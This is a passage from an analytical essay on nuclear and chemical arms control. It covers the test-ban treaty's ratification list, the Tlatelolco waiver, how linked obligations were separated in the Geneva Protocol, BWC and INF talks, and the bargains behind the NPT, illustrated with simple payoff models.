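India had sought an end to nuclear testing since 1954, when its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt. *CTBT remains an elusive goal*, from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the test ban of those years as a first step toward nuclear disarmament. India held to that aim in Geneva, arguing that a ban on explosions alone would let the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals and improve them with computer simulations and laboratory work, while stopping other countries from catching up. It asked for a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within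 a fixed period. The five refused, and in June 1996 India announced that it would not sign the treaty.

India also objected to the list, arguing that making the treaty depend on its ratification put pressure on a sovereign state to join an agreement it had rejected. The conference worked by consensus, so India could block the text, and the talks ended on 9 August without unanimity. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the conference would normally have adopted the treaty itself. Australia instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed no consensus and adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. India could still prevent the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

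India's demand for a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons was a linked pledge, and it had a serious argument behind it, since the narrow ban did favour states that had already tested. But five governments would have had to meet the condition together, and none was close to accepting a timetable. India's later conduct suggests that the timetable was not its only concern. It tested in May 1998, and that September its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the General Assembly that India was ready to conclude its talks with other governments so as not to delay the treaty beyond September 1999. Nobody had agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons in the meantime, but India now had its test data and faced sanctions for testing. It is hard to tell how much each contributed to the shift.

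Pakistan voted for the treaty in 1996 but would not sign unless India did. It tested within weeks of India in 1998, and that autumn its government also indicated that it might join if others did not coerce it. Pakistan's condition was as specific as Egypt's over the chemical weapons ban, and India could have met it by signing. But because India was waiting for the five nuclear powers to set a date for disarmament, Pakistan was in effect waiting for that too.

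The US Senate rejected ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect all cheating or maintain its warheads indefinitely without tests. Without US ratification, other countries faced little pressure to join, and neither India nor Pakistan has signed.

### The nine missing ratifications

By September 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, including Tonga's that summer. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required are still missing (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

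Only two of the eight states for which the drafters built the list, Britain and France, have ratified the treaty, compared with 33 of the 36 that the neutral rule added. So the threshold worked well on states that had little to lose from a test ban and badly on those that had a lot to lose, as the example with the cost of 25 would predict. Even if the other six of the original eight ratified, Egypt, Iran and North Korea could still hold up the treaty. Those three are on the list because the drafters used a neutral rule to keep it from looking arbitrary.

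The payoffs also explain why the list has put so little pressure on the holdouts. In the model, a state loses a lot by refusing because no state restrains itself until the treaty takes effect. In practice, nearly all states stopped testing anyway, so a holdout already gets most of what the treaty would give it, and it keeps the option to test by not ratifying. Its choice is closer to 18 outside against 13 inside than to the model's 0 for refusing against 13 for joining.

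Disarmament Diplomacy, a British journal, calls Article XIV the treaty's "Achilles heel" in its summary of *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations. The treaty provides one remedy. If it is not in force three years after opening for signature, the states that have ratified it can ask for a conference on how to bring it into force sooner. These conferences can urge the missing states to join, but they can't shorten the list of states that must ratify. A paper for the 2025 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), noted with regret that there had been no tangible progress since 2023 towards ratification by the remaining nuclear states.

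Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty, has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify it together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). This would spare each of them the risk of going first, the same problem that arose between Egypt and Israel over chemical weapons. Six other countries would still have to ratify before the treaty could enter into force, but several of them would lose the excuse they have had since 1999.

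### How far the norm holds by itself

Before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature, states had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests. Since then they have carried out fewer than a dozen, by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, credits the treaty with helping to establish a norm against testing, although it is not in force. It's difficult to separate the treaty's effect from other causes. Russia had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty was written, and the older nuclear states had plenty of data from earlier explosions. But the treaty gave states a common definition of what they were refraining from, and its signatories funded a worldwide network of sensors that makes an ordinary test very hard to hide.

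That network and its data centre already operate provisionally. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in remarks the association published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that they work better than the negotiators expected. The right to short-notice inspections on the ground begins only when the treaty takes effect. Floyd says that the sensors can pick up even a relatively small weapons test anywhere, but Kimball is concerned about smaller explosions. The five nuclear powers in the NPT all understand the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, and a very weak one might escape detection or look like a chemical blast or an earthquake.

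That gap has left the accusations of 2025 and 2026 unresolved. Russia and China both denied President Trump's claim that they were testing in secret. The United States says China tested at its old site at Lop Nur in 2020, but according to Kimball the data from the treaty's network and other civilian stations are inconclusive, and nobody has independently confirmed the American claims. If the treaty had been in force with China as a member, another member could have asked for an inspection.

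The United States has been looking for other ways to detect secret nuclear tests. A state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. In October 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment that imitated this with conventional explosives to help analysts recognise a muffled nuclear test. The same month, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Kimball recommends voluntary openness at the former test sites, an idea that campaigners proposed as early as 2005 and some governments then dismissed as premature. Visits could partly replace the missing inspections, though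 either country could end them at any time.

The norm against nuclear testing has held so far, in that the United States had not carried out any new tests a year after Trump ordered them. But governments no longer speak of it as settled. In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, said it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*.

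Some lawyers and diplomats have looked for ways to give the treaty effect before all 44 listed states have ratified it, and Carlson (2019) reviews several. One is provisional application, under which willing states carry out a treaty among themselves while they wait for the others. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The states that negotiated the test ban would have to agree to it now, decades after they wrote the treaty. The Latin American states included a similar option in their own treaty from the start.

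### The waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. On paper its threshold was even stricter than the test ban's. Article 28 of the original text, in the IAEA's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, set four requirements:

1. Every state in the region had to ratify.
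2. Outside states responsible for territories in the zone, such as Britain and the Netherlands, had to ratify a first protocol that applied the ban there.
3. Every nuclear power had to ratify a second protocol, in which it promised to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members.
4. The region's states had to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

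Under the same article, any signatory could waive some or all of these requirements by a declaration, either when it ratified or later. For a state that waived all of them, the treaty took effect as soon as it deposited the declaration, whether or not the other states had joined. Once eleven states had done this, they would set up an agency to run the treaty.

Mexico and El Salvador were the first states bound by the treaty, in April 1968. By 25 April 1969, eleven states had ratified it and waived its conditions for entry into force, according to FAS's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, so its agency could begin work. If the treaty had required every state to join before it took effect, it would not yet have bound any of them.

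Early members also gained protection that outsiders did not. The nuclear powers' promise in the second protocol covers only the "Contracting Parties", which the treaty defines as states for which it is in force, so as each nuclear power ratified the protocol, its promise protected Mexico but not Argentina. In the ten-state model an outsider gets the full benefit of other states' restraint, whereas here part of the benefit came only with membership, which made joining early more attractive.

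The waiver also had drawbacks. Until all four requirements were met, the zone covered only the members' own territories, including their territorial sea and airspace, and not the large areas of the Atlantic and Pacific that the treaty would eventually cover. More seriously, the members gave up nuclear weapons while the two countries in the region most able to build them were still free to do so.

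The dates in the Dutch treaty database, Verdragenbank, show how differently the larger states and Cuba used the article.

| State | Signed | Ratified | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | May 1967 | January 1968 | May 1994 |
| Chile | February 1967 | October 1974 | January 1994 |
| Argentina | September 1967 | January 1994 | January 1994 |
| Cuba | March 1995 | October 2002 | October 2002 |

Brazil ratified early but did not waive the requirements, so for 26 years it could present itself as a supporter of the treaty without being bound by it. For part of that time it ran a secret nuclear programme. Chile also ratified without a waiver, in 1974, and became bound on the same day as Argentina, its neighbour and rival, which had signed but waited to ratify. All three were practising conditional accession, and the treaty gave Brazil and Chile a respectable way to do it.

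Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, so the waiver did not cause the change in 1994. It did give them a working treaty to enter once they had settled their rivalry, and let them enter it without Cuba. Cuba had long refused to join while the United States kept its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but it signed in 1995 and ratified in 2002 with the base still there. It had dropped its condition, as most Arab states had done with theirs on chemical weapons. If the treaty had needed every state in the region, Cuba alone could have delayed it until 2002, 34 years after it first bound any members.

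A similar clause would have done less for the test ban. Most of the 179 states that have ratified are non-nuclear members of the NPT and had already promised not to acquire nuclear explosives, so waiving the list would have added little to their obligations. They would have gained a permanent organisation and inspections on one another's territory, but not at China's test site at Lop Nur, because China would still be outside the treaty. Britain and France might have waived too, but the nuclear powers that insisted on the list did so because they did not want to stop testing while others could continue. Mexico and its neighbours had a reason to go first because they mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of their own countries, which each could do on its own territory.

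## Obligations that had to be separated before a ban was agreed

Few linked pledges include a waiver like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco. If a link blocks agreement, governments usually have to split the obligations and settle one without the other. They did this with poison gas and submarines in 1925, with biological and chemical weapons in 1971, and with medium-range missiles and missile defence in 1987. Since the 1990s they have tried and failed to do the same with a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs.

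An agreement reached after obligations were separated may have had other causes. A government can drop a condition because it has come to want the ban for its own sake, or because it cares less about what it was holding out for. The separation explains the agreement only if the reluctant government saw the remaining obligation the same way before and after.

### Submarines and poison gas

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington that covered two subjects. *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922), as published by the US State Department's historians, has four articles on attacks against merchant ships, mainly by submarines, and one that bans the use of gas in war. Under Article VI, none of it would take effect until all five signatories had deposited their ratifications.

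In *Geneva Protocol negotiations*, a longer history of the gas ban, Zanders explains that after months of talks the delegates had managed to restrict only two new kinds of warfare, and put both in one treaty. No government had demanded this combination as a trade.

The submarine articles caused the trouble. Britain wanted the conference to abolish submarines, but France, Italy and Japan objected. Elihu Root, an American delegate, drafted a compromise. It restated the existing law, under which a warship could not sink a merchant ship until the people on board were safe. It also proposed a new rule that would bar submarines from attacking merchant ships at all, but only once the rest of the world had accepted it. Britain's Arthur Balfour persuaded the others to make the new rule binding among the five without waiting for anyone else. *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*, a 1927 U.S. Naval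 Institute article, judged that Britain had won "a generous half of the loaf" after failing to get submarines abolished.

France had a much smaller surface fleet than Britain and considered submarines essential to its security. An American advisory committee had described the submarine as "particularly an instrument of weak naval powers". France therefore had the same kind of reason to hesitate as Egypt had over chemical weapons, because the treaty would have limited the submarines France used to offset Britain's stronger navy without limiting Britain's battleships.

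The French government never formally refused to ratify. When Britain inquired in 1924, the government replied that a ratification bill had been before a parliamentary committee for some time, according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, for 1 April 1925. The other four signatories ratified, but on 5 August 1925 a British minister confirmed that their obligations depended on ratification by all five, and he could recall no protest to France (Hansard). The delay also kept other countries out, because the United States had promised to invite them to join but could not do so without France's ratification, as Zanders notes. In 1922 Colombia's delegate to the League of Nations suggested that the League write its own gas convention, and the League's Assembly referred the idea to a commission.

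A conference on the arms trade in Geneva ended the link in June 1925, after a little more than three years. At first the delegates seemed likely to create a new link, between a ban on exporting gas and a ban on using it. The United States proposed the export ban. Nearly all the delegates on the military committee replied that this ban would favour countries with their own chemical industries, so it was worth little unless states also gave up using gas. They agreed to leave the ban on use to a special conference later. On 5 June the Swiss delegate objected that they could do more. Theodore Burton, for the United States, then proposed making the gas article of the 1922 treaty a separate document that any state could sign. The delegates signed it twelve days later as the Geneva Protocol.

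France ratified the protocol in May 1926, according to NTI. The wording on gas closely followed the article that France had left unratified for four years. Nothing suggests that France had changed its view of gas in the meantime, so separating the obligations very probably caused the agreement.

Cutting the link meant that Britain had to give up the rule that would have kept submarines away from merchant ships. In 1930 the British prime minister told the House of Commons that there was "no hope" for it (Hansard, 21 May 1930). The five powers agreed on the older, weaker rules separately. According to *Submarine and Place of Safety*, they put these rules in a naval treaty that year and confirmed them in 1936, and this time France signed.

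The split also kept an important member, the United States, out of the gas ban until 1975. The US Senate had approved the 1922 treaty without a dissenting vote, according to *Primary Documents*, an online history, but the separate protocol needed a new vote. Zanders finds that institutions with a stake in chemical weapons grew stronger in the early 1920s, so the protocol probably faced more opposition at home than the treaty had. If Article VI had let four willing states go ahead without the fifth, the United States would have accepted a gas ban about half a century earlier.

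### Biological and chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol covered both gas and germs, and for the next forty years diplomats mostly treated them as one subject. Britain proposed splitting them on 6 August 1968, when its minister Fred Mulley gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a paper on microbiological warfare (CBW Events, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*). The British government later told Parliament that it expected more progress if negotiators handled the two separately, and that biological warfare was perhaps the more urgent subject because of its consequences (Hansard).

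The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on banning biological and chemical weapons together, and in 1969 they put forward a draft treaty that covered both. Many non-aligned states agreed, fearing that a ban on biological weapons alone would weaken the Geneva Protocol and make chemical weapons look acceptable. The United States gave them some reason for suspicion, because it was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and had not yet joined the protocol. Lord Brockway, a British peer, thought the Soviet Union had a different motive and was reluctant to accept a ban while China was absent from the disarmament talks.

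The disagreement lasted more than two and a half years. During that time the United States separated the two kinds of weapon in its own policy. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together two different programmes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. That November President Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely. He kept chemical weapons but promised not to be the first to use lethal ones. In March 1971 the Soviet Union changed its position and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

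The states that had wanted a joint ban received a promise in Article IX, under which the parties affirm the aim of prohibiting chemical weapons and undertake to continue negotiating in good faith towards early agreement, as a British minister told Parliament in November 1971 (Hansard). The promise resembles the one on disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IX set no deadline for agreement, so a state that kept negotiating without agreeing to anything was arguably complying with it.

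The chemical treaty opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological one. Negotiators kept talking in between, but for much of that time they disagreed about inspections. Progress came after Iraq used gas on a large scale in the 1980s and the Soviet Union accepted, in 1987, that inspectors could visit suspicious sites at short notice. These events explain the timing better than Article IX of the biological treaty, although the article helped keep the subject on the agenda.

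Britain and the United States were willing to separate biological from chemical weapons because they had decided that biological weapons were not worth having, and so gave up almost nothing by banning them. The Soviet motive is harder to judge. The Soviet Union had certainly not lost interest in the weapons, because within a few years of signing it was secretly building a larger biological weapons programme. It may have accepted the treaty because nobody would inspect its laboratories. If so, the split helped to produce an agreement partly by making the ban easy to sign for a state willing to cheat.

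### What the separate biological treaty lost

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no declarations, no inspectors and no organisation to send them. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Britain's 1969 draft would have let the victim of a biological attack ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, but the agreed text left this out. Britain's proposed duty to help a victim survived as Article VII, according to *Meaning of Emergency Assistance*, a study of that article. The parties agreed to set up a small support unit only in 2006.

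In April 1979, four years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States questioned this explanation the next year but had no right under the convention to inspect the site. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive biological weapons programme in breach of the treaty.

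Critics of the split can argue that a joint treaty on chemical and biological weapons would have included inspections. Armies took gas seriously, so governments would never have given it up without inspections, and an inspectorate for chemical plants could also have covered biological laboratories. Biological weapons seemed to have so little military use that negotiators banned them without inspections. Once that treaty existed, governments had less reason to add inspections. They negotiated a system of inspections between 1995 and 2001, but the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and, in another example of the transparency–security trade-off, would expose secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies.

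That rejection also supports the case for separate treaties. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones, because a small laboratory can quickly grow a dangerous quantity with equipment that also makes vaccines. A joint treaty might have failed because of this, leaving states with no ban on possessing either weapon in 1993. The separate biological treaty also made it illegal for its parties to have these weapons at all, which is why Yeltsin had a breach to acknowledge.

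Whether negotiators should split two bans depends on how much each is worth and how long splitting would delay the harder one. Suppose that over thirty years a biological ban is worth 2 a year and a chemical ban 5 a year. If negotiators keep them together, both begin in year 15 and yield 7 × 15, or 105. If negotiators split them, the biological ban starts immediately and yields 60. The chemical ban then has to yield more than 45 for splitting to be better, so it must start before year 21. In this example, splitting is therefore better if it delays the chemical ban by less than six years.

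If the separate biological ban is worth only 1 a year because it lacks inspectors, it yields 30 over the period, and the chemical ban must supply the other 75, which takes fifteen years. The split then breaks even only if it causes no delay. Nobody knows the real values, or whether the split delayed the chemical treaty. The disputes over inspections would probably have arisen either way, so the weakness of the biological treaty is a better-supported drawback of the split than any delay to the chemical one.

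### Medium-range missiles and missile defence

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and agreed in outline to remove all American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe within five years. Each side could keep 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. They also discussed deep cuts in strategic weapons. Gorbachev offered all of this as a package, on condition that Reagan accept tight limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against missiles, partly in space. Reagan refused, and the two leaders left without an agreement.

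The Soviet Union insisted on linking a treaty on medium-range missiles to SDI, though not consistently. In a statement of 3 March 1987, published by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan recalled that he and Gorbachev had agreed in 1985 to seek a separate treaty on these missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Milestones* calls the return to SDI in the talks "a familiar setback". The Reykjavik package then blocked the missile treaty for four and a half months.

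The link made sense for strategic weapons, because a country that cuts its long-range missiles has fewer left to retaliate with and would worry more about a defence that might stop most of them. The connection with medium-range missiles in Europe was much weaker, and the Soviet government's announcement of 28 February 1987 reflected this. It said the government would take those missiles "out of the block of issues" and sign a separate treaty without delay. It added that an agreement on strategic arms would still depend on keeping weapons out of space, because of the "organic interrelationship" between the two. The full statement is in a cable from the American negotiators, the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987).

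American visitors had been telling Soviet officials that the package approach made progress impossible and that the two sides should negotiate each subject separately. *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a National Security Archive document collection, includes one such conversation. Three days before the announcement, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum analysing a visit by Henry Kissinger and other prominent Americans. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, had also argued in Moscow that month that the Soviet Union should drop the link, because missile defence in space would not work well.

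Two American observers in Geneva, Richard Perle and Senator Richard Lugar, thought the Soviet government also hoped the change would increase European opposition to a loose reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty that would have allowed SDI tests, the Los Angeles Times reported. In its statement, the Soviet government also challenged the Americans to prove their repeated claim that a missile treaty would be easy to reach outside the package.

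American officials counted about a dozen unresolved issues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obstacles to Missile Pact Remain*. The biggest was the United States' insistence on linking shorter-range missiles to the main agreement. The Soviet Union wanted to discuss these missiles in separate talks, but on 27 March Reagan refused, saying that limits on them were needed to make the main agreement effective (Reagan Library).

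The argument over the Pershing II, an American medium-range missile, shows how either side could get around a treaty that banned one type of missile but allowed a close substitute. The United States wanted the right to convert Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles by removing a stage. On 28 February, Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, told the American Paul Nitze that this would change nothing, because the United States could modify the missiles again to restore their range. Nitze suggested avoiding the complications by eliminating all the medium-range missiles, including the 100 warheads on each side, and speeding up talks on the shorter-range ones.

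The final treaty took roughly that form. NATO's foreign ministers approved the plan in the summer, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated both groups of land-based missiles and provided for intrusive inspections. The negotiators had dropped the link to SDI but still linked missiles that could replace one another.

The treaty had to be separated from SDI because Reagan was not going to give up SDI for it. In an interview published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012), Gorbachev recalled that the Soviet leadership had concluded that its medium-range missiles in Europe were a mistake, because they had given the United States a reason to deploy the Pershings. If the leadership already thought so at Reykjavik, the treaty was worth having on its own, and Gorbachev had been withholding it as leverage. Between October and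 February he seems to have changed his mind about how much he could gain by withholding it, rather than about the missiles. The leadership's changed view of the missiles made the treaty possible, and separating it from SDI then led to an agreement within the year.

The Soviet Union gave up little when it stopped making a ban on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to missile defence. It kept that condition for strategic arms until 1989 and signed a treaty reducing them in 1991. The United States never deployed the space-based defences it had planned. But because separate treaties covered missile defence and medium-range missiles, the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 did not by itself release Russia from the INF Treaty. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists concerned with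 nuclear weapons, counts the loss of both treaties among the reasons arms control has eroded.

### Bomb material, existing stocks and weapons in space

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a ban on producing it for weapons. Members disagreed about whether the treaty should also cover material that states already had. The Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, proposed a mandate that left the question open so that talks could start, but the talks lasted only a few weeks in 1998.

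Pakistan has insisted most firmly that the treaty cover existing stocks, because India has more material. *Arms control crossroads*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, argues that a ban on production alone "would institutionalise asymmetry". Suppose one state has enough material for 200 weapons, its rival has enough for 100, and each adds enough for 10 a year. A production ban today would fix the ratio at two to one. After ten years without a ban, it would be 300 to 200, or 1.5 to one, so the weaker state has a reason to wait.

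This reason to refuse a ban disappears if the stronger state can produce faster. If the stronger state adds enough material for 30 weapons a year, the ratio after ten years is 500 to 200, and the weaker state would have done better to accept the ban. Pakistan's refusal therefore makes most sense if it expects to narrow the gap. Pakistan could also be refusing in order to press India to reduce its stocks, but this would work only if India valued an end to Pakistani production more than the material it gave up. In terms of the two-obligation example, the second obligation may require too great a sacrifice.

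From about 1999, China insisted that negotiations on fissile material begin alongside negotiations on preventing an arms race in outer space, which the United States refused to hold. China had a substantive reason, since American missile defences could stop some of its warheads. If a defence could stop half of them, China would need twice as many to have the same effect, and it would need fissile material to make them. The link was especially powerful because the Conference on Disarmament cannot start negotiations without a programme of work that every member accepts.

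China relaxed this demand in 2003. In May 2009 the conference adopted a programme that provided for negotiations on fissile material but only discussions on space. Pakistan allowed the programme to be adopted but then blocked the decisions needed to carry it out. It was particularly concerned that the United States and other suppliers had exempted India from restrictions on nuclear trade in 2008. The exemption let India import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons.

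The events of 2009 are the best evidence that the link to space was not the only obstacle. Members separated the two subjects, which removed one veto, but no treaty followed because Pakistan also had a veto and its interests had not changed. Before then, Pakistan may have found it convenient to let China take the blame for the delay.

Governments are still making these demands more than thirty years after the mandate. The conference opened its 2026 session on 19 January, and the major powers' positions were moving further apart, according to *High Level Segment of Conference on Disarmament (CD) 2026* (2026), a review by the Pakistani research institute CISS. CISS reports that Russia again called for a legally binding agreement on weapons in space.

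If Pakistan dropped its demand about stocks, the treaty would lose its only means of reducing the existing inequality, and most of the world's bomb material would stay outside the ban. Keeping the demand delays the treaty and lets Pakistan go on producing fissile material. The delay matters less to the other nuclear states than it might, because the United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they stopped producing it for weapons, and analysts generally think China stopped decades ago, although it has made no formal promise.

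Supporters of the ban could take it out of the conference, as Australia did with the test ban in 1996. That would get around Pakistan's veto over the talks but would not make Pakistan join. A treaty without Pakistan would mostly bind states that have already stopped production, and India would have little reason to stop while Pakistan continued.

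## Bans accepted in return for another commitment

Some governments have accepted a limit because they were offered another commitment in return, while Pakistan has held out for one and received nothing. Non-nuclear states renounced nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. Ukraine gave up the warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for reactor fuel and security assurances. China and India agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals once richer countries offered to pay for the change. Russia approved the START II arms treaty on condition that the United States keep its limits on missile defence. Governments kept some of these commitments and broke others, and much of the difference lies in when each one fell due.

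### Paying at once, in parts or later

In the earlier bargain over two obligations, state 2 loses 3 by carrying out A and gains 4 when state 1 carries out B. State 1 gains 5 from A and loses 2 by carrying out B. If they carry out A and B on the same day, neither has to trust the other. If state 2 completes A first, it risks losing the full 3 and has nothing left to withhold if state 1 doesn't carry out B.

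They could also divide both obligations into ten equal parts, with state 2 going first each time. State 2 then risks only 0.3 at any moment and gains a net 0.1 each time state 1 reciprocates. If state 1 cheats on the tenth part, state 2 still finishes with 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If state 1 cheated on the last part, state 2 would break even with four parts and lose with fewer.

Instalments are weakest at the end, because state 1 saves 0.2 by skipping its last payment and loses nothing. If state 2 foresees this, it will withhold its own last part, which gives state 1 a reason to skip the ninth payment, and so on back to the first. The arrangement can still hold if nobody knows when it will end, or if a state that cheats would also lose something outside the schedule.

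| Commitment given | Commitment promised in return | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renouncing nuclear weapons (NPT) | Negotiations on disarmament | No date | No talks under way in 2026 |
| Extending the NPT for good, 1995 | A test-ban treaty | By the end of 1996 | Adopted in 1996, still not in force |
| Extending the NPT for good, 1995 | Efforts toward a Middle East zone | No date | No zone |
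| Ukraine's strategic warheads | Reactor fuel | Alongside the warheads, 1994–1996 | Russia delivered it |
| Ukraine's strategic warheads | Respect for its borders | Indefinitely | Russia broke it in 2014 and 2022 |
| Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals | Money for substitutes | Every three years | Donors are still paying |
| Russian approval of START II | Continued limits on missile defence | Already in force | The United States left in 2002 |

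### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT took effect in 1970 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and provides for members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

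Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have received nuclear technology gradually, and a supplier can stop deliveries if a customer breaks the rules. From 1992 the main exporting countries also refused most nuclear trade with states that did not accept full inspections, so membership had a clear commercial value. They reduced that value in 2008 by exempting India, which has never joined the treaty.

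The disarmament promise was vaguer. During the negotiations, India and other non-aligned states asked for specific steps, such as a test ban and an end to the production of bomb material. The superpowers refused to write these into the treaty, and Article VI was the compromise. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty includes bringing disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but no member has found a way to enforce it. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states. In 2016 the court dismissed the three cases that had gone forward, against Britain, India and Pakistan, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

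Article X gave the non-nuclear states one scheduled point of leverage, because it required members to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority could settle the question. Indonesia and other non-aligned states favoured renewable 25-year periods, which would have let members reconsider the bargain at each renewal. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. By May 1995 more than a hundred members supported them, enough to win a vote, but a treaty that many members had voted against extending would have been weaker. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, therefore assembled a package that members could adopt without voting.

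Besides the extension, the package contained a stronger review process, a list of principles for disarmament, and a resolution on the Middle East. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution because Arab states would not otherwise accept the extension quietly. Without naming Israel, it called on every state in the region to join the NPT and work toward a zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

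The non-nuclear members made their commitment under this deal immediately and permanently. Of the promises they received in return, only the one on the test ban had a firm deadline, and governments adopted that treaty in September 1996. The principles also called for an early ban on producing bomb material, but talks on it have never properly started.

In 2010 NPT members agreed that a conference on the Middle East zone would meet in 2012. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place because the states of the region had not agreed on terms. The sponsors of the test ban could largely deliver what they had promised, at least as far as a finished text, but the zone depended on Israel, which was not an NPT member and had promised nothing.

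This unmet promise led directly to the failure of the 2015 review conference, where, according to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States blocked agreement over a proposal for a conference on the zone. The next two review conferences also failed, but for other reasons. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2026 the main obstacle was the wording on Iran. The 2005 conference had failed partly because the United States would not reaffirm disarmament steps that members had agreed in 2000.

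Disarmament still affected the outcome in 2026. The five nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. The final version no longer asked them to resume arms-control negotiations urgently, only to hold "constructive dialogue". *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes a similar weakening of accountability. Earlier drafts required the nuclear states to report on their progress in interactive sessions in every review cycle, but the last draft required this only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary". Elbahtimy found that by then many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the document passed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the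 outcome to both the five states' resistance on disarmament and the Iran war.

The nuclear powers have reduced their arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, mostly because of agreements and parallel decisions between Washington and Moscow. Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control*, notes that no bilateral agreement is left and that all five powers are modernising their arsenals. Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260, and France announced an increase in March 2026. The Arms Control Association reports SIPRI's finding that active stockpiles grew in 2025 even though the total, which includes retired warheads, probably fell.

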